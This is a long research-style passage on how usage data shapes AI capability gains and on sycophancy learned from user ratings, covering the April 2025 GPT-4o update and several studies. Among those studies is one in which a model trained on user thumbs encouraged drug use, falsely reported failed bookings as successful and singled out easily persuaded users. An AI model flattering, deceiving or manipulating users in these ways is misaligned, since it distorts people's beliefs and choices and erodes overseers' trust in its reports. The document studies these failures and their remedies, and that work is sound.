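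Many skills have no good test. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the tasks were in computing and maths, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although people in both fields do most of their work on computers. The researchers think benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to specify and check. A model could therefore become much better at managers' work, perhaps because many managers use it, without raising the scores that forecasters look at.

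### Training on logs with different tasks

A more direct test is to train a model on logged conversations and see whether it improves mainly at the tasks they contain. The Allen Institute for AI ran a similar test in 2024 by removing WildChat's real conversations from the training data for its open model Tülu 3. The model got slightly worse at most skills, with the largest drop on AlpacaEval, which uses the kind of open-ended requests people make of chatbots.

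In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 15,000 examples of real users' reactions, also from WildChat. Their method splits each reaction into separate points. If someone writes, "That date is wrong, and could you use a cooking analogy?", the correction applies to any good answer, so the model learns it as default behaviour. The analogy is optional, so a separate add-on learns when such a change would help. The method ignores unrelated requests and anything too vague to act on.

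The larger model's scores changed as follows:

| Test | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | +3.8 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | +2.5 |
| New requests from the same source | +1.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | −0.1 |

Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to the mix of tasks. The log contained a lot of coding (22.6%), information seeking (17.4%) and editing (13.6%), but little of the knowledge-heavy reasoning that MMLU-Pro tests. They also trained models on MemoryBench, a set of tasks in which another model simulates the user. More than half of the tasks involved writing or creative work, and another third involved analysis. The test tasks had a similar mix, and the larger model's average score on them rose from 49.8 to 53.2.

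The explanation is plausible, but the two logs also differed in how usable their feedback was. Li and colleagues judged the feedback fully usable for 97% of the tasks in MemoryBench, compared with about 50% of those from real users. The gap was almost as large between similar tasks, so better feedback may account for some of the improvement on MemoryBench.

The MMLU-Pro score may also have stayed the same simply because a user who asks for a shorter answer teaches the model how to respond without teaching it any chemistry. The method penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and the add-on left every MMLU-Pro answer unchanged. Even a log full of chemistry questions might not have raised the score unless users had supplied the right answers. Similarly, Singh and colleagues' training on Chatbot Arena data didn't improve general knowledge.

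A stronger experiment would use the same kind of feedback in both logs, vary only the mix of tasks, and give both models all the tests. If the model trained on coding conversations improved most at coding and the one trained on history conversations improved most at history, the task mix would be the likely cause.

### What search engines learned from clicks

In a cleaner experiment in April 2020, the small search engine Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries using twelve different amounts of its data on past searches, from all of it down to 0.1%. The algorithm stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the amount of usage data. This is close to the comparison in the definition of steering, where one system has different histories of use.

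The researchers found that extra data mattered most for rare queries. Suppose people have clicked on results for "weather" a million times and on results for an obscure spare part five times. With a tenth of the data, the search engine has 100,000 clicks for "weather" but none for the spare part, because the experiment rounded half a click down to zero. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in the study, so they had a large effect on overall quality. The researchers concluded that a small search engine could produce results about as good as Google's if it had Google's usage data.

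If chatbots work like search engines in this respect, extra conversations will help most with unusual requests, for which the developer has few other examples. A forecaster who ranks skills by their share of use would put those requests last. But a language model depends less on its logs than a search engine does. It can learn to repair a spreadsheet from textbooks, forum posts and simulated tasks, while a search engine has few ways besides its logs to find out which page about a spare part people prefer.

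### Mathematics without many users

Research mathematics is the clearest case of a skill that improved without much demand from users, since it's a very small part of what people ask chatbots for. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they spent about 100 years of agent time on one problem, which no ordinary customer would have paid for.

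A few expert users might still have influenced what the model could do. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Even if they did, a survey of usage shares would not show it, because the prompts came from one specialist.

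OpenAI had a computer check the proof. Automatic checking is valuable in training because it lets a model practise far more than it could with users. A shopkeeper, for example, won't wait through 5,000 attempts to repair the same workbook. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that a developer can cheaply copy a software environment with its tests, run many copies at once, reset them and replay them.

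A checker is also much more reliable than a person when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 attempts, it will produce about five correct solutions, and a perfect checker will approve only those. Suppose human judges also approve every correct solution, but mistakenly approve 1% of the wrong ones. They will approve about 50 wrong solutions along with the five correct ones, so only about 9% of the approved solutions will be right. A model trained on their approvals would mostly learn from mistakes.

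Automatic checking works only when someone can state the task precisely enough for a program to judge the result, as with a proof. A program can't tell whether a condolence letter will comfort a widow, so users' reactions may be among the best evidence a developer has for that kind of work. The mathematics results show that heavy use isn't necessary for fast progress, but they don't show how much use matters for tasks that no program can check.

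### A simple forecasting model

A forecaster could combine these influences in a small model. Let $m_i$ be what the company spends on training tasks for skill $i$, in millions of dollars. Let $c_i$ be the skill's *checkability*, the fraction of that spending that turns into reliable practice, and let $u_i$ be the skill's share of use in percentage points. The amount of useful practice is then

$$S_i = c_i m_i + \lambda u_i$$

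where $\lambda$ says how much practice each percentage point of use provides. The predicted gain in the skill's score is

$$g_i = G + b \log_2 \frac{S_i}{\bar{S}}$$

Here $G$ is the average gain across skills, and $\bar{S}$ is the geometric mean of the practice amounts. $G$ depends mostly on compute and algorithms. Every doubling of practice adds $b$ points, so extra data and money have diminishing returns.

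The numbers in this example are invented. The average gain $G$ is 10 points, $b$ is 2, and each percentage point of use is worth 0.4 million dollars of perfectly checked practice. Half of all use goes to skills outside the table.

| Skill | Share of use | Checkability | Spending ($ million) | Practice | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 10% | 0.8 | 75 | 64 | 13 points |
| Mathematics | 5% | 1.0 | 30 | 32 | 11 points |
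| Writing | 30% | 0.2 | 20 | 16 | 9 points |
| Spreadsheets | 5% | 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 7 points |

Writing is used most but ranks third in improvement here, so usage alone would not predict which capability improves most. Mathematics and spreadsheets have the same share of use, but their gains differ by four points because of differences in spending and in how easily results can be checked.

We can also use the model to estimate the effect of a change in use, holding $\bar{S}$ at its original value to keep the arithmetic simple. If the share of use going to mathematics tripled from 5% to 15%, practice in mathematics would rise from 32 to 36, and the gain would rise by only about a third of a point. Doubling the spending on mathematics would add 1.9 points. For writing, ten more percentage points of use would add about 0.6 points, the same as another 20 million dollars of spending, because so little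 of that money turns into reliable practice.

These results depend heavily on $\lambda$, and nobody outside the companies knows its value. It probably differs by skill, since a coding tool records whether people kept an edit, while a chatbot often records nothing useful. The model also leaves out transfer between skills, and it counts users' requests as practice even when the AI fails every time and there are no successes to reward.

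To test whether usage data improve a forecast, a forecaster could fit the model to several past releases and predict the gains in the next one. The forecaster should compare this forecast with two simpler ones, one assuming that every skill will gain the same amount and the other that each skill will continue its recent trend. If the usage-based forecast isn't more accurate than both, the forecaster can ignore the usage data.

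### When skill comes before use

Even a successful forecast wouldn't show that usage caused the improvement. If a company keeps training its model to program because its own engineers need the help, other programmers will start using it too. Heavy use would then predict the next improvement in programming, even if the company had never looked at its usage logs.

A forecaster can reduce this problem by comparing skills that models are equally good at today and that have improved equally fast, but that people use to different degrees. A company's plans could still raise use and skill together. For example, a company that intends to sell a model to banks may advertise it to bankers and train it on financial work at the same time.

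Other biases make usage look less important than it is. Scores on the most popular skills may already be near the maximum, which leaves little room for measurable gains. People also don't ask for things they know a model can't do, so a skill that is about to appear may have almost no recorded use.

Controlling for spending can also hide part of the effect of usage, because companies often spend in response to demand. Suppose customers' requests led the company in the example to spend $8 million of its $12 million on spreadsheets. If the forecaster removes only the practice that comes directly from users, the predicted gain falls by 0.8 points. If the forecaster also removes the $8 million, it falls by 4 points. The 4-point drop is the better estimate of steering by usage, because without those customers there would have been neither the conversations nor the extra spending.

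The delay before usage affects a model also varies widely. Cursor could turn users' reactions into a new version of Composer in about five hours. The web crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended around May 2026, about four months before the model's launch, so a forum post from July could not have reached it through that crawl. A stored conversation may affect a model years later. A forecaster who compares this month's usage with this month's scores will miss some effects and may get the direction of others wrong.

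The largest practical obstacle to forecasting improvements from usage is that companies don't publish their logs. The public surveys of ChatGPT and Claude use broad categories such as "practical guidance", which don't correspond to any benchmark. The companies could make much better forecasts themselves, but they have little reason to publish them and show competitors which data are useful.

### Learning from changes in the rules

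Changes in privacy rules could help to separate cause from effect, because they alter the training data for reasons that have little to do with a model's skills. The usual method, called *difference in differences*, compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one:

$$(Y_{\text{affected, after}} - Y_{\text{affected, before}}) - (Y_{\text{other, after}} - Y_{\text{other, before}})$$

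Meta's decision in 2025 to train on questions from users in the EU may be an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next model's score in Polish rose from 60 to 70, while its score in a comparable non-EU language rose from 58 to 65. General improvement would account for 7 points of the Polish gain, and the users' questions might account for the other 3. But Meta had said it wanted to improve its models' knowledge of European languages, so it may also have added other Polish text.

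Regional differences in how many users opt out of training are hard to use as evidence. If many Brazilians opt out, comparing Brazilian users with Argentinian ones would show little, because both get the same model. The forecaster has to compare skills that depend on conversations from Brazil, such as filling in Brazilian tax forms, with similar skills that don't. Differences between what people who opt out ask for and what everyone else asks for could also skew the comparison.

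GitHub's April 2026 policy may offer a better test, because it covers individual Copilot subscribers but not business customers. If the subscribers' data matter, Copilot should improve more in programming languages popular with hobbyists than in COBOL, which is now used mainly in banks and government offices. GitHub could check this with the acceptance rates it already measures for each language.

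Small effects would still be hard to detect. In Amin's comparison, the typical gap between a model's expected and actual science scores was 8.2 points. If changes in scores varied by about that much, a study comparing 20 affected skills with 20 unaffected ones would have a typical error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily miss a real effect of 2 points. Detecting that effect reliably would take more than 250 skills in each group, far more than most public comparisons contain.

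Changes in default settings could provide another test. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) switched the default search engine of some Google users to Bing, and many didn't switch back. If a phone maker changed its default chatbot, the new default would gain many users who hadn't chosen it for its strengths. If it later improved more at the things those users ask for than at other things, it would be harder to argue that its skill at those things had attracted the users.

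A developer could run an experiment instead of waiting for such an accident. It could sort its logs into a few hundred kinds of task, pick half of those kinds at random, and train one small model on them and another on the rest, with the same number of examples and the same compute. If each model improved more on its own half, the developer could directly measure how much the logs matter and get a value for $\lambda$.

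## When users reward flattery and dependence

A developer has to decide how far to trust its users' ratings before training on them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly on such ratings, and soon withdrew it. The update showed *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users, flatter them or endorse what they do when that isn't warranted.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The April update included the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, more recent data, and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. But the finished model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

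OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory added to the flattery in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't publish the reward weights or report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

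Changes that look fine separately can fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. The primary reward scores a frank answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, scores the flattering answer 0.8 points higher. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, the frank answer leads by $0.7 \times 0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.18$. Now suppose memory makes flattery more personal and therefore more popular, and another change makes the primary reward worse at recognising frankness. Each change could be small enough to leave the frank answer ahead on its own, but together they could put the flattering answer ahead.

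| Changes made (invented numbers) | Primary reward's preference for frankness | Thumbs reward's preference for flattery | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.180 |
| Thumbs and memory | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.060 |
| Thumbs and the other change | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.075 |
| All three | 0.45 | 1.20 | −0.045 |

Training would favour the flattering answer only in the last row.

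OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The automatic tests generally had good results, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable numbers and released the model. Because users' approval had been both a training reward and a reason to launch, the A/B test was a poor check on a fault that users liked.

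The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update.

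### Why people approve of answers that don't help them

A thumbs-up records how an answer seemed to a user just after reading it. Users often can't check whether the answer is right, they like being agreed with, and bad advice may cause harm only weeks later.

A chatbot can mislead someone without stating anything false. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. If the rule is "any even numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two", the examples 8, 10, 12 fit both, so they make the guess seem more likely without testing it. An unmodified GPT chatbot made people less likely to find the rule and inflated their confidence as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Random examples that fitted the true rule worked better because some of them contradicted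 what people expected.

People also seem to rate a chatbot lower for disagreeing. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, each prompted differently. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter the user to different degrees, and one was given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%.

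The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to get comments from one on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated the flattering versions no better than the ordinary one. The final emails were about equally good in all groups, so the versions people found more pleasant don't seem to have made their emails worse. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed small differences.

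### What flattery does to people

Flattery matters more when someone asks for advice about a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the results describe older models.

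In the most realistic of the team's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who got a critical version. They also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. User ratings would therefore have rewarded the flattering version even though it left people less willing to apologise.

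The study had no neutral chatbot, because readers tended to take neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot, which was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and found smaller effects. Their longest experiment randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot didn't spend less time with other people, but they were almost as inclined to ask it for advice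 as to ask friends and family.

The shift seems to come from feeling understood. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. For users of the flattering chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

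Evidence about dependence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. But lonely people may both use companions more and feel worse later, and 63% of the original group didn't take part in the second survey.

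### How users rated disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what users of Claude rewarded. The paper calls a conversation potentially *disempowering* if it could give the user false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. In one pattern, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user to send word for word. In another, it confirmed a user's belief that relatives and government agents were following them.

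Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The most common severe type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements in ways that went against their own values, partly because many already regretted it. A common complaint about messages Claude had drafted was "it wasn't me".

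Ratings can therefore reveal harm once a user notices it, but someone who still believes a false story has no reason to give a low rating. These are correlations, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

### What models learn from such ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on ratings like these. A small Llama 3 model trained over many rounds on the thumbs of simulated users, in four settings:

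- Users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement.
- Users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their own opinions.

The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It also failed to mention the dangers of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

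Not every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the team ran another version in which only 2% did. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else proper advice. It told them apart by hints in their messages, such as signs of being easily convinced.

This small group matters because the model can treat it differently without losing reward from other users. Suppose an approved reply scores 1 and a rejected one scores −1. Honest advice for everyone averages 0.96 ($0.98 - 0.02$), and encouragement for everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the 2% and giving everyone else honest advice averages 1, the highest possible score.

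In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to comfort simulated users, some of whom wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model had no information about which users wanted this. The runs differed only in the share of these validation seekers, which ranged from none to half. The team then tested each trained model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. For every ten-percentage-point increase in validation seekers, the model sided with writers who were at fault three to four percentage points more often. When training included no validation seekers, that rate stayed at about its original 34%.

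The model could have become worse at seeing who was at fault, or it could have become readier to side with anyone. To separate these, the researchers used two measures from signal-detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the share of blameless writers the model sides with, $F$ is the share of writers at fault it sides with, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A high $d'$ means the model treats the two groups very differently, and a low $c$ means it sides with people readily. Raising the share of validation seekers from zero to half lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. The original model sided with 61% of blameless writers and 34% of those at fault. The changes in $c$ and $d'$ would raise those rates to about 79% and 50%.

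The model still distinguished between the groups, but it had become more willing to endorse writers in all of them. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The model's endorsement of writers at fault rose by 11.1 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by 12.7 points when they did not. These figures come from one of the study's model judges. The effects were somewhat larger with another judge, and the effect was smaller with a third, more lenient one.

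This is one of the clearest experiments on how a mix of users can steer a model, because the training was otherwise the same. The mix changed what the model did with its judgement but left the judgement itself unchanged. The users were simulated and the model was small, so the effect could be quite different in size in a commercial chatbot. Of six publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy, five also sided more often than their base models with writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Other differences in training may explain this.

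### Remedies and the evidence for them

The obvious remedy is to give users' ratings less weight. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the lower weight led to fewer false goodbyes, but the team didn't measure sycophancy. In the Qwen experiment, validation seekers had a roughly steady effect, which suggests that a lower weight would reduce flattery without removing it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues from theory that the fault lies in people's preferences, so a more accurate reward model would reproduce it. A developer with a reliable way to detect agreement could penalise it directly, but it would be harder to do this without losing what makes preference training useful.

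Another remedy is to ask people for ratings later, when they know more about the outcome. In *RLHS* (2025), people used a chatbot to decide whether to buy something, rated the chatbot, then rated it again after learning how the purchase would turn out. One model had trained on immediate ratings and another on ratings made with some knowledge of the outcome. The first model's immediate ratings were slightly higher, at 3.74, but they dropped sharply when people learned the outcome. The second model averaged 3.71 after people knew the outcome, significantly higher than the first.

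Developers can learn how a purchase turned out more easily than how advice about a marriage did. If they measure return visits instead, they could reward dependence, because Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to return to the flattering chatbot. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several behaviours over several periods. A developer can then see which behaviour the model being trained is exploiting, and reward or penalise each one separately.

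Developers can also use a model as a judge to catch what users miss. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filtering often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of their trips, which the judge was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples.

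A judge's independence from users also matters. Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced a reward based on users' emotional reactions with a model's rating of the whole conversation, and the judge's instructions didn't mention agreement. When half the users sought validation, the trained model's endorsement of writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty still rose by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the original reward. The judge could read the users' happy replies and probably picked up their preferences from them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a standard reward model that was supposed to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much.

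Developers also need separate tests for flattery, but the standard ones can miss harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on standard sycophancy tests, and safety data sometimes improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. One common test counts a warm reply as validating even when it tells the user that they were wrong. The Qwen team compared replies to users who were at fault with replies to users who weren't, including some who asked for honesty, and caught a change that the standard tests missed.

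### How flattering the models of 2026 are

Scores from 2026 come from very different tests and can't be compared with each other:

| Model | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Agreement with the user's stated opinion (NLP Survey) | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy under repeated pressure (TruthfulQA) | 59.6% |
| Claude, March–April | Sycophancy in all personal guidance | 9% |
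| Claude, March–April | Sycophancy in relationship guidance | 25% |
| Claude, March–April | Sycophancy in spiritual guidance | 38% |

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to identify sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't.

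Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations based on the ways people pushed back. Claude produced two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. On a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects. Many things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement. But the case suggests that developers can use people's conversations with a model to make later models less flattering, if they look for faults in those conversations instead of counting users' approval as success.

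In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly" less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but cautioned about "wet blanket" responses. A model that objects to everything would pass many tests for flattery but still give poor advice. All these models now have successors, which may score differently.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

If most people prefer a supportive chatbot, a company that trains it to disagree may seem to be deciding what is good for them. Some people have real reasons for their preference. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found people who valued ChatGPT's validation in users' discussions of it, including one who credited it with improving her mental health. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that an AI which imposes its own values can also disempower people, even when the intentions behind it are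 good, and add that deferring to someone else's judgement isn't always a mistake.

One reply is that following the ratings would also override some users. In the Qwen experiment, people who asked for honesty got more flattery because other people had rewarded it. A company that limits the influence of those ratings may be giving people the honesty they asked for. Flattery can also harm people outside the conversation, such as a friend who never gets an apology, and protecting them isn't paternalism towards the user.

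People's immediate ratings may also conflict with their later judgement, as they did in the shopping experiment. If a developer uses the later rating, the user still makes the decision. This doesn't work for people who never discover that they were misled, so in those cases the developer has to rely partly on its own judgement of what is true.

In 2025, OpenAI responded by giving users more control, including a choice of personalities. This suits different users better than a single default, but it doesn't protect someone who chooses flattery. When the Qwen model was trained with information about which users wanted validation, it learned to side with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault.

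A chatbot can often be supportive without endorsing what someone did. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warmer tone did not significantly change whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. So a developer could keep much of the warmth people value and still have the chatbot tell a user they owe a friend an apology.

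## Why some user groups get a less well aligned model

In the Qwen experiment, people who asked for honesty got more flattery because other users had rewarded it. Whole groups can get a worse model in a similar way. If few of a chatbot's users write in Swahili, the company can train a model that does well on average but serves Swahili speakers badly. Researchers call this *representation disparity*.

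A model's *alignment quality* for a group is how reliably it follows the members' intent, tells them the truth, refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. If the shopkeeper with the wrong yearly total writes in Swahili, a chatbot that is less well aligned for Swahili speakers might fix the wrong sheet, invent a tax rule or refuse to look at financial records. It might also help a swindler write a message in Swahili that it would refuse to write in English, and most of the victims would be Swahili speakers.

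### How a small gap between groups can grow

People who get bad service may leave, and the next model then has less of their data to learn from. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this loop with the formula

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the number of users in group $k$ in round $t$, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. $R_k$ is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the model serves it, and $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of users who stay. Each round, the developer retrains the model to minimize the average loss across all current users.

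In a simple example, one group wants the answer −1 (say, a very short reply) and the other wants +1 (a very long one), but the model has to give everyone the same answer $\theta$. A user's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the answer they want, and the share who stay each round is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. If the groups are equal in size, $\theta = 0$ gives the lowest average loss, so everyone has a loss of 1 and 37% stay. If 1,000 new users join each group every round, each group settles at about 1,582 users, 582 of whom stayed from earlier rounds.

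If one group happens to have 1,600 users and the other 1,564, the best average answer moves towards the larger group by $36/3{,}164$, or about 0.011.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Users now | 1,600 | 1,564 |
| Loss | 0.977 | 1.023 |
| Share who stay | 37.6% | 36.0% |
| Users who stay | 602 | 562 |
| Users in the next round | 1,602 | 1,562 |

The gap has grown from 36 users to about 40. As long as the gap is small, each round multiplies it by $3/e$, or about 1.10, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds. Eventually the larger group gets almost exactly the answer it wants, and the smaller group has only about 1,019 users, nearly all of them newcomers who soon leave. Equality between the groups is therefore unstable, because any chance difference will grow.

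This result depends on how readily people leave. If the share who stay were $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$, a gap of 36 would shrink to about 24 in one round, because newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, would make up a larger share of each group. Everyone in the example also gets the same answer, but a chatbot can answer one person briefly and another at length. Improving it for one group therefore doesn't have to make it worse for the other.

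*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result. It applies when any rise in a group's share of users makes the retrained model keep more of that group and fewer of the other. Under some further assumptions about how the process starts, a group whose share begins to shrink will then keep shrinking. Whether chatbots meet the condition on retention is an empirical question.

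### Training for the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to train for the worst mix of users within a set distance of the actual mix, instead of for the average user. The developer minimises

$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le r} E_Q[\text{loss}], \qquad D(Q,P) = E_P\left[\left(\frac{Q}{P}-1\right)^2\right]$$

where $P$ is the actual mix of data, $Q$ is any other mix, and $r$ is the greatest distance allowed. This doesn't require knowing which group anyone belongs to. In practice, the developer picks a threshold, ignores every example whose loss is below it, and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 1, an example with a loss of 3 adds 16 times as much to the total as one with a loss of 1.5.

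In the example with −1 and +1, an answer of 0 gives the best worst-case result, regardless of which group is larger. Each group then keeps 37% of its users, so the gap between them shrinks from 36 to about 13 in one round.

The team also tested the method on people. Online workers retyped tweets in African American or standard American English using an autocomplete tool, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. On the African American English tweets, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the tool from 70% to 85%. Scores on the standard American English tweets fell slightly. But the researchers assigned the tweets at random, so many workers may not have spoken the dialect they were typing. They also simulated the later rounds from the survey answers, because a live test over many rounds would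 have cost too much.

The guarantee gets weaker as groups get smaller. To be sure of covering a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, Hashimoto and colleagues set the distance at

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2$$

which is 16 for a 20% group and 2,401 for a 2% group. That is more cautious than necessary, since a mix made up entirely of the 2% group is only 49 away from the actual mix. But even at a distance of 49, the worst case could be any other 2% of the data, including spam, mistakes or sabotage. The complaints about correct refusals that Peng and colleagues found in WildChat made up about 0.3% of their data. Worst-case training could give such complaints more weight, because a sensible reward model would predict them badly.

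The method can also make results worse for everyone else. If 98% of users want +1 and 2% want −1, ordinary training gives an average loss of about 0.08, while an answer of 0 gives everyone a loss of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues base their aim on the philosopher John Rawls's argument for making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and they acknowledge that critics find this too averse to risk. Many people would share that objection when it comes to a chatbot's tone. The objection is weaker for safety, because refusing to write a scam in Swahili does not make the model worse for English speakers.

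### Differences between languages

In the models tested so far, safety differs much more between languages than accuracy does. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open models on the same harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. High-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, each made up more than 1% of it, while low-resource ones, such as Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, each made up less than 0.1%.

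| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
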